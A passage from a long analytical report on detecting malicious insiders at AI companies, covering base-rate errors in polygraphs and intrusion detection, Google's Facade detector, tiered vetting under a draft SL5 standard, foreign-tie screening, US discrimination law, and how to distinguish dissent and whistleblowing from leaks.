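| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The figures imply false-positive rates of about 16 percent at the suspicious threshold and 0.4 percent at the friendly one. At the friendly threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly, but a test that passed everyone would be correct even more often.

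The same polygraph looks much better in a criminal investigation, because the base rate of guilt is higher. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, the suspicious threshold would catch 4,000 of them and flag about 800 innocent people, so 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. So success in solving crimes is poor evidence that a method will work for screening staff.

The National Research Council also worried about people who pass, because officials in several agencies seemed to believe that passing cleared someone of suspicion. When the threshold is set to flag few innocent people, most spies pass, and the council thought that Robert Hanssen would probably have gone undetected for years even if the FBI had tested him three times. It concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not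 to action against the person. In 2006 the Energy Department stopped using the polygraph to screen people unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

### Axelsson's argument and Google's detector

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that looks for attacks on computers. In its example, a small network with a couple of dozen users produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day, and each affects ten records, so only 20 of the million records are evidence of an intrusion.

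Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught a more realistic 70 percent of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58 percent of its alarms would be right. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of its alarms would be right. Axelsson thought that at that rate nobody would care when the alarm went off. Several detectors he reviewed had published false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than he required.

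Axelsson based his conclusion on assumed numbers, and he acknowledged that detectors might still meet the standard. But his example shows why an employer should ask what a vendor's false-positive rate is a percentage of. If the rate is 0.1 percent of employees, three people at the invented AI company would be wrongly flagged. If it is 0.1 percent of events, a company that logs 10 million events a day would get 10,000 false alerts a day.

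That second calculation comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a detector that Google has used since 2018. Facade looks for people opening files or systems that someone with their job and colleagues would not normally use. To test it, 15 Google employees spent two weeks trying to reach sensitive information outside their own work, including, in one scenario, unpublished AI research and model weights. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have found three or four of the 15.

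This is a strong result for a company with more than 100,000 employees, because ten people a day is less than 0.01 percent of the workforce. The test used real activity at Google rather than simulated office logs. But it assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they investigated, and even then 11 or 12 attackers would have escaped. Most of the people investigated would also have been innocent, as they would be in an ordinary week, when there are far fewer thieves.

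Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect someone who misuses files directly relevant to their own job. Linwei Ding took such files while Facade was in use, so he may have been the kind of thief it tends to miss.

### How rare are malicious insiders?

Nobody knows the true base rate of insider threats, at AI companies or elsewhere. The National Research Council could give only rough bounds for US security agencies. It counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, and said that the real number of threats might be ten times what the press had reported. It still thought the rate was almost certainly far below 1 percent.

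The five known cases at AI companies cannot provide a better estimate, because they leave out every incident that stayed hidden, and nobody has a reliable count of everyone who had access. The estimate also depends on what counts as an insider incident. Kantchelian and colleagues cite figures in which 67 percent of companies had about 20 to 40 insider incidents in 2022, but these include accidental harm. Counting accidents as theft would make a system for detecting theft look much more useful than it is.

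The table below shows how the results would change for the original test, with its 90 percent sensitivity and 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Base rate | Innocent people flagged per guilty person | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.5 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55.5 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 555.5 | 0.2% |

If malicious insiders were ten times as common as the example assumes, about 85 percent of the people flagged would still be innocent. About one employee in 19 would have to be malicious for half the flags to be correct. Uncertainty about how common malicious insiders are therefore doesn't change the main conclusion, though it greatly affects how much a monitoring programme is worth.

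The base rate can be high after a known incident. If a secret file turns up at a rival and exactly one of the six people who had access must have leaked it, the base rate among them is 1 in 6. The same test would then be correct for 78 percent of the people it flagged. Searching the logs of six people after a known leak is therefore much easier to justify than searching everyone's logs in case there has been one.

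### When a low hit rate is acceptable

Defenders of monitoring can reply that most flags don't need to be right. Smoke alarms usually go off because of burnt toast, and people keep them because checking the kitchen is easy and a fire is terrible. In the same way, acting on a flag is worthwhile if

p × L > c + (1 − p) × h

where p is the probability that the flagged person is guilty, L is the loss that the action would be expected to avert if they are, c is the cost of the action, and h is the harm it does to someone innocent.

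Suppose a theft would cost the company $10 million and a two-minute log check would expose one thief in ten in time to prevent the loss, so L is $1 million. With p at 1.8 percent, the expected benefit of checking one person is about $18,000. The analyst's time costs perhaps $3, so the check is easily worthwhile even if the company puts the harm of intruding on an innocent person at $50. Checking all 153 people would take about five hours.

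Suppose a suspension would certainly prevent the $10 million theft, so its expected benefit is about $177,000. Paying an engineer to stay at home for two weeks might cost $20,000, and an innocent person's damaged reputation, lost work and possible resignation might cost another $200,000. Allowing for the small chance that the engineer is guilty, the expected cost is about $216,000. This exceeds the benefit, so the company should not suspend people on the flag alone.

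All these dollar figures are invented, and a larger loss would reverse the second result. If the theft would cost $100 million, the inequality would favor suspending all 153 people over doing nothing. But the company could first spend an afternoon checking work orders and asking questions, so suspending people immediately prevents only the loss that might happen during that afternoon. If a thief had a 1 in 100 chance of finishing the theft in that time, L would fall to $1 million, and suspension would again cost far more than it saved.

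Stronger action is easier to defend once the second test has reduced the list to about ten names. But nearly four in five of those people are still innocent, so pausing their access to the weights for a day would be better than sending them home. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* seeks a similar compromise between acting on every signal and ignoring them all, by calculating how long to wait before responding.

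The National Research Council accepted part of this reply. It thought a suspicious threshold could make sense where false positives do little harm. Rejecting a nuclear physicist does more harm than rejecting a baggage screener, it noted, because the physicist is harder to replace and would find it harder to get a comparable job. A specialised AI engineer is probably closer to the physicist. The Council also thought that polygraph screening might deter some spies even if it caught few, though it found little research on deterrence. But it advised against deciding the matter by a numerical cost-benefit analysis, partly because there is no scientific way to measure staff morale and a slightly better chance of catching a spy on the same scale. The inequality is still useful for separating mild actions from harsh ones, as long as nobody takes the dollar figures too seriously.

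### What false alarms cost

A two-minute check is a small burden only while analysts do it properly. Alert fatigue sets in when analysts receive so many alerts that they skip some or misjudge them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures this fatigue partly by the share of alerts that get no decision, and lists the base-rate problem as one of the main causes.

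Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied security alerts at an American supercomputing centre with a security team of nine. Network monitoring there produced 115 million alerts in about four years, with between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About 0.01 percent were connected to successful attacks. Another 49 percent correctly matched a security rule but had a legitimate explanation, as an engineer's planned copy of a large dataset would. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks the researchers examined.

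These alerts mostly concern outside attackers on an unusually open network, and software handled some of them automatically, so an insider programme might have a much lighter workload. But the count covered only one monitoring tool. Missing a real alert can also have serious consequences. Yang and colleagues note that the retailer Target's security software raised alerts before its data breach, but its staff did not act on them.

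People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1 percent of bags contained one as when 50 percent did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets more often, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Security analysts may have the same problem. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports that people trained on alarms that were right 52 percent of the time later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than people trained on alarms that were right 12 percent of the time.

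Having a second analyst review the most serious alerts may be a better use of money than planting fake attacks to keep analysts alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not catch more cancers than having a second person look at each scan.

False alarms also harm employees. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter from its automated checks on staff. The department rated 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent as high risk, and reviews took 13 days on average. These ratings don't establish guilt or innocence, so they don't give a false-positive rate. A security executive at the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs.

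Such delays can grow quickly. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation at the main US vetting agency tripled in a single quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. In an earlier case, the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph results. A commission on FBI security found that these had left the officers in "practical suspension", some for years, so their careers stalled without any finding of guilt.

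Some innocent people can also be more likely than others to draw suspicion. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may show the same bodily responses on a polygraph as people who are lying. The same may be true of truthful people who know others think they are guilty, so an earlier false alarm could make a second one more likely.

With many indicators, a small difference between groups in the chance of matching each one can become a very large difference in the chance of being flagged. In Pollanen's example, each indicator has a 0.5 percent chance of matching an innocent person. If the chance were 1 percent for innocent engineers who work at night because they look after children during the day, they would be more than 300 times as likely as their innocent colleagues to reach the threshold of 15 matches. Raising the threshold would produce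 fewer false flags overall but increase this ratio.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers should study false positives as carefully as successful detections. An AI company could do this by recording the cause of each false alert and whom it flagged. If the same night-shift engineers kept being flagged, the company could change the indicator and stop asking them to explain their working hours.

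## Vetting scaled to access, and the use of foreign ties

Vetting scaled to access can spare many innocent people an investigation by focusing on the few employees who could do the most harm. An employer rarely knows how likely any employee is to be malicious, but it knows what each one could do because it decides what they can access. A receptionist gets a basic background check, while an engineer who can copy the model weights gets a much deeper one, even if the company trusts them equally.

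The company vets Ellen more closely because of her job, so the extra scrutiny implies nothing about her character. It also gives the company a reason to ask whether she needs the access at all, since vetting her less would save money and be more pleasant for her.

### Five levels for AI staff

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) works out this idea in detail for AI companies. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, and no company has to follow it. It is designed to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

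Every position gets a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them.

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and baseline checks, repeated every 18 months | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A confidentiality agreement and notice of monitoring |
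| SenL-2 | Same form, deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Same form, deeper checks | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and with referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Also gives notice of travel; needs a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5, custodians of model weights | As for SenL-4, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of activity in restricted systems | Also follows special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

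Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Any critical operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, one of whom must be a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider the two-person rule especially important because private vetting is limited. The rule would still work if vetting missed a spy, unless the second person was also a spy.

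Vetting at the lowest level is more intrusive than the principle of scaling it to access would suggest. All staff fill in a form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, which asks about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health matters. The government gives applicants for low-risk jobs a shorter form. A receptionist at an AI company could therefore have to disclose more about her family than many civil servants do, and the company would repeat her checks almost as often as those of someone responsible for protecting model weights.

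The draft leaves open whether any private company can vet people well enough to stop a major intelligence service. A company can check degrees and court records and call referees, but it cannot search intelligence files. A service that spends years preparing an agent can prepare the referees too. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. They have also not settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

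In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, proposes that CISA and the main US vetting agency develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, with exceptions to employment law if necessary. The essay cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. But that commission is a public regulator with powers from Congress, and no comparable body supervises the screening of AI engineers.

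### How the US government grades jobs and people

According to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a government guide, US agencies already base the level of vetting for a position on how much damage its holder could do. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, divides sensitive national security positions into three grades. Someone in a noncritical-sensitive position could do significant or serious damage, someone in a critical-sensitive position exceptionally grave damage, and someone in a special-sensitive position damage beyond estimation.

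The grade determines how deeply investigators look. Agencies then judge the findings using Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since 2017. It contains 13 guidelines on subjects such as debt, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Many of these subjects also appear among the critical pathway's predispositions and concerning behaviours. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, a large debt counts for less if it came from a medical emergency and the person is repaying it.

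SEAD-4 asks officials to consider the whole person, including how long ago something happened and whether it is likely to happen again. This is much better than adding up points. But as in the Human Reliability Program, any doubt counts against the applicant. That may be reasonable for access to nuclear secrets, but it would be harsh as a general rule for hiring engineers.

Under the older system, investigators re-examined people with clearances only every five or ten years, so someone could fall deeply into debt in the second year without the agency noticing. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. After an alert, an investigator should check that the record belongs to the right person and matters for the job. The delays and backlogs described earlier occur when the searches produce alerts faster than people can resolve them.

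ODNI's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) require agencies to train their investigators and ensure that they treat people with fairness, dignity and respect. A company that uses the government's questionnaire would do well to adopt these requirements too.

### What AI companies do

AI companies have been hiring people who know the government's methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 24 November, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. OpenAI also uses turnstiles and tented spaces to wall off parts of its offices. At Meta, staff outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need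 approval to visit.

Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, but the newspaper's account doesn't explain how the company grades its staff. In a filing before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said that people had sought jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Background checks do little against an applicant who uses a real person's clean record, so the company first has to establish who the applicant is.

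The best-known hiring figures come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces. Reuters published them on 12 November 2026, and Ma (2026) repeated them two days later in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
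| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Their number rose steeply, but the AI companies were also growing quickly, and the count depends on which jobs Revelio classifies as counterintelligence. Some of these employees may mainly track outside hackers.

Job adverts give a better idea of the work. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). In early 2024, OpenAI had sought an insider-risk investigator with only three years' experience. Anthropic's internal risk investigators handle technical alerts and may conduct "sensitive interviews" with employees.

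Huxiu also reports that Michael Evanoff, security chief of the camera company Verkada, recommends financial and social-media checks for companies whose work affects national security, regular financial checks after hiring, and polygraphs where necessary. The polygraph is the weakest of these suggestions, because the National Research Council advised against using it to screen staff.

These efforts may still not be enough. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security reviews placed both companies below SL3, the first of RAND's security levels to cover insiders.

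Vetting scaled to access should also be strictest for the people at the top, where it is hardest to enforce. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia after admitting to an affair with an executive at another company. According to reports that Ma cites, US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her. China has denied any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets were compromised. A security recruiter quoted by Huxiu says that security teams have no veto and executives do what they like.

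Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that a recruiter's approach may begin with a business introduction, drinks or a dating app. He says the signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep secrets. Some of these signs also appear in ordinary new relationships, so a company would do better to teach staff to recognize them than to investigate every employee who starts dating someone.

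### Foreign ties as a warning sign

Foreign ties are worth considering because intelligence services recruit people they can reach, and a government can reach its own citizens more easily than most other people. It can offer a patriotic engineer a laboratory at home or threaten the parents of an unwilling one. An engineer whose parents are threatened may hand over a file despite being entirely loyal to the company. Linwei Ding's secret posts at Chinese companies would have been among the most informative signs in his case if Google had known about them.

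Foreign nationality is a much weaker sign because it is so common. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, cite an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite a study that found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their first degrees in China.

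Suppose that 70 percent of a company's engineers were born or educated abroad and that one engineer in 1,000 is a malicious insider. Even if every malicious insider came from the foreign group, the chance that a given member of it was malicious would be only

0.001 ÷ 0.7 = 0.0014

or about 1 in 700. A sign that 70 percent of staff share can never make guilt more than about 1.4 times as likely, however many spies have it.

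A single nationality could be more informative. If citizens of one country made up 10 percent of the engineers, and every malicious insider were among them, the chance that any one of them was malicious would rise to 1 in 100. Even at this upper limit, 99 percent of the people under suspicion would be innocent. The real chance would be lower because some insiders would come from elsewhere, such as Robert Hanssen, the Chicago-born FBI agent who spied for Moscow.

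Treating foreigners as suspects also makes a company's other problems worse. Khawam and Schnabel point out that China recruits AI researchers, including people with no ties to China, and that excluding foreigners would push talent towards foreign competitors. Engineers who expect suspicion may also hesitate to report an approach from a foreign official, since the report would draw attention to their foreign ties, and the company would then lose one of the few warnings that could arrive before a theft.

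### Contacts and conduct instead of passports

US export rules offer a partial alternative. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They commonly use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access which technology and under what conditions.

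Under one provision of ITAR, the rules for defence technology, nationality alone does not prohibit access. For certain transfers, an organisation can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on.

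Khawam and Schnabel want AI companies to combine this test with vetting scaled to each employee's access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, would also face a review of their substantive contacts. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, which could include a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an adapted version of SEAD-4. Companies would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

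Suppose one of Ellen's colleagues is a Chinese citizen who phones his parents every Sunday, and another is an American who does paid consulting for a company funded by a foreign government and hasn't told his manager. Under a nationality rule, investigators would look into the first engineer and not the second. If the company instead reviewed contacts and conduct, and included Americans in the review, it would find the consulting.

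But the test would also flag the first engineer, because he keeps in contact with Chinese citizens and probably visits them. An immigrant with a normal family life can hardly avoid substantive contacts, so a company that merely counts them will in effect be judging engineers by nationality again. It would do better to give family calls little weight and look for money, a second employer or concealment. A reported tie is usually less worrying than a hidden one, although a relative whom a government could threaten remains a risk even when the company knows about them.

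SEAD-4 handles foreign ties reasonably well for government staff. Its criteria include which country is involved, how close the relationship is and whether it creates a real risk of pressure, and it does not disqualify an American merely for holding a second citizenship. However, agencies mostly use it for US citizens. One mitigating factor is a deep and longstanding attachment to the United States, which a researcher who arrived from Shanghai last year cannot have. An AI company that copied the guidelines unchanged would reject many people because they arrived recently.

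Vetting an employee's contacts and conduct cannot settle every case, because releasing some technology to a foreign employee requires a government licence whatever the vetting finds. The employee must stay off the controlled work until the licence is granted. The rules make exceptions for some partner countries but have none comparable for China. Under ITAR, the policy is to deny licences to share technical data with Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies would probably have to keep some engineers out of certain weapons-related tests, but they would not bar those engineers from advanced models altogether.

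### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both. According to DW, the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

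Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order, which makes the government's reasoning hard to assess. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation. The government could still impose similar controls on later models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

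As a measure against insiders, the order was too broad and too narrow. It cut every foreign employee off from the models, regardless of job or conduct, and did nothing about American employees who might be in debt to a rival. The usual export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. If the order followed that definition, it would not have covered someone in the position of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI, who had been a permanent resident since 2020. However, the Commerce Department's order also covered users around the world, so catching insiders may not have been its main purpose.

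A week before the order, the White House had offered a different approach in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. Under the memorandum, these partnerships could include help with personnel vetting. That could fill the main gap in private vetting, because the agencies hold the files that companies cannot search.

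Companies may still have reasons to be cautious. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are already helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives find the help one-sided. Anthropic told investors in October that its positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman) reports that the government approved 219 people for the company's skilled-worker visas between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. An engineer on such a visa might reasonably worry about giving a list of relatives and foreign contacts to the government that decides who can stay.

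### Discrimination law and the right to see the report

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most US employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring, dismissal and conditions of work. National origin means where a person or their family comes from, which differs from citizenship. A company that gave extra vetting interviews only to engineers with Chinese names would probably break this law, even if those engineers were all American citizens. A rule that looks neutral can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group much more than others and the employer cannot show that the job requires it.

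Title VII makes an exception for jobs that carry a national security requirement under a statute or a presidential order. A private code such as the SL5 standard would not qualify a job for the exception. Immigration law separately bars many employers from discriminating by citizenship against Americans, refugees and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas lack this protection, though Title VII still covers them.

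Employers that screen workers to comply with export rules can still face legal claims over how they do it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had required newly hired permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, which the export rules did not demand. A company can avoid this mistake by asking only for what a specific rule requires, and can reduce the wider risk of such claims by asking everyone at the same level of access the same questions.

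In California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background. The employer must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Applicants can then point out errors, such as being confused with someone of the same name who owns shares in a military supplier.

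A real agent can use the same right to learn what investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the state's procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

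This would protect the government's sources, but an engineer could lose a job because of a mistake that nobody at the company could see. The government's own clearance system is fairer, because a person who is refused a clearance generally gets a written explanation, as full as national security permits, and a chance to reply and appeal. If agencies start to advise AI companies on whom to trust, the engineers should get at least the same protections.

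### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. In one of its serious cases, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from American companies. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding from grant agencies that they had Chinese posts or funding, often without alleging that they had spied or stolen anything.

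MIT Technology Review published an analysis of 77 of the initiative's cases in December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. The rest were not necessarily innocent, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach, but the number of people charged was a poor measure of the number of spies.

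Two cases show how the errors arose. FBI agents watched Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, for nearly two years without finding evidence of espionage. Prosecutors then accused him of concealing a part-time post at a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. Prosecutors had also charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, with hiding ties to China on a grant application. They dropped the case in January 2022 after Energy Department officials said he had not been required to disclose them.

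The Justice Department ended the initiative the next month. It said a review had found no bias in the prosecutions, but accepted that the programme had created the impression of a lower standard for people with ties to China. The initiative did considerable damage to trust. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

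An AI company's mistakes would do less harm than a failed prosecution but would be easier to make, because no judge or jury would test the evidence. Chen's case suggests that before a company treats an unreported tie as a sign of deceit, it should check that it had clearly told the engineer to report it.

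## Dissent, leaks and whistleblowing as risk signals

Engineers who think a model is unsafe can look a lot like engineers with a grudge. They may argue with managers, refuse to help with a launch, or withdraw from a team they no longer trust. Greitzer and colleagues' raters worried most about disregard for authority and disgruntlement, and a supervisor could honestly record both in an engineer with safety concerns.

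Disgruntlement is unhappiness with how the company treats the employee, while dissent is disagreement with what the company does. The two often mix. An engineer who loses an argument about safety may feel slighted, and one who misses a promotion may start to notice faults in the company's safety tests. An employer cannot see motives, so it is better to look at what the person does with the company's information.

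Suppose Ellen, an engineer, learns that her company released a model before finishing the safety tests it had promised the public. She could respond in several ways.

| What Ellen does | Kind of act | Usual position in California |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in meetings and on the team's messaging channel | Internal dissent | Lawful; her protection depends on what she reports and on company policy |
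| Signs an open letter calling for slower AI development | Public advocacy | Lawful if she reveals no secrets; the state restricts punishment for political activity |
| Sends the test results to the state attorney general | Protected disclosure | The company may not retaliate if she reasonably believes that it broke the law, and in some cases if she reports a grave danger |
| Sends the same results to a reporter | Unprotected leak | The company can usually dismiss her and may sue |
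| Sells the training code to a rival | Theft for gain | A crime, and grounds for a lawsuit |

The categories can overlap. If Ellen tells her manager that the company has broken the law, her internal dissent is probably also a protected disclosure.

An engineer who opens another team's test results and saves a copy may leave the same logs whether she plans to contact the attorney general or a reporter, until she contacts one of them. If she has also been quarrelling with her manager, software that includes personnel records in its risk scores will rank her higher. The software could flag her before she makes a protected disclosure, and if the company suspends her because of the alert, it might face a retaliation claim.

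### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement about slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for doing so. The statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

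The copy of the signatory list that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work. Signing was therefore public advocacy, and for many signatories it was hardly dissent.

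A signature would be a poor warning sign. The invented company has 3,000 staff, three of them malicious insiders. If 330 staff signed, as at OpenAI, and all three insiders were among them, 99 percent of the signatories would still be innocent.

Some signatories criticised their employers. One Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A manager at Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build AI smarter than humans while nobody knows how to control it. Both used their real names, which a thief trying to avoid attention would be unlikely to do. Another 267 people signed anonymously, perhaps because they feared their managers or just wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

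Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who signed by name, resigned in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon's resignation was also the main motivation for a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A scoring system based on conflict and departure dates would have rated him a high risk that month, although his warning did not rely on secret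 files.

An earlier letter from 2026 is a harder case because it put pressure on the signatories' own employers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged them to resist military demands for looser limits on AI. Managers may well have disliked the letter, but it was advocacy and gave them no reason to search anyone's downloads.

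### How OpenAI traces leaks

The Information reported in February 2026, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, staff give the text to the system, which can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. Palazzolo's summary of the original report, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, also mentions access logs, which could help distinguish people who opened a file from people who only had access to it.

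The tool produces a list of possible sources, which an investigator still has to check. It is unclear whether it has caught anyone, or how this version of ChatGPT differs from the ordinary one. The Decoder suggests it may be based on an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers had described publicly. Outsiders also don't know how often its suggestions are wrong, who may use it, or whether it excludes messages to lawyers and the company's reporting hotline.

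Suppose investigators are looking for the source of an article that contains three secret facts. One appeared in a channel with 400 members, another in a document that 60 people could open, and the third in a document that 25 people could open. If only six people had access to all three, and the reporter had a single source, the leaker is one of the six. But reporters often combine several sources. If one person revealed the first fact and another revealed the other two, all six might be innocent.

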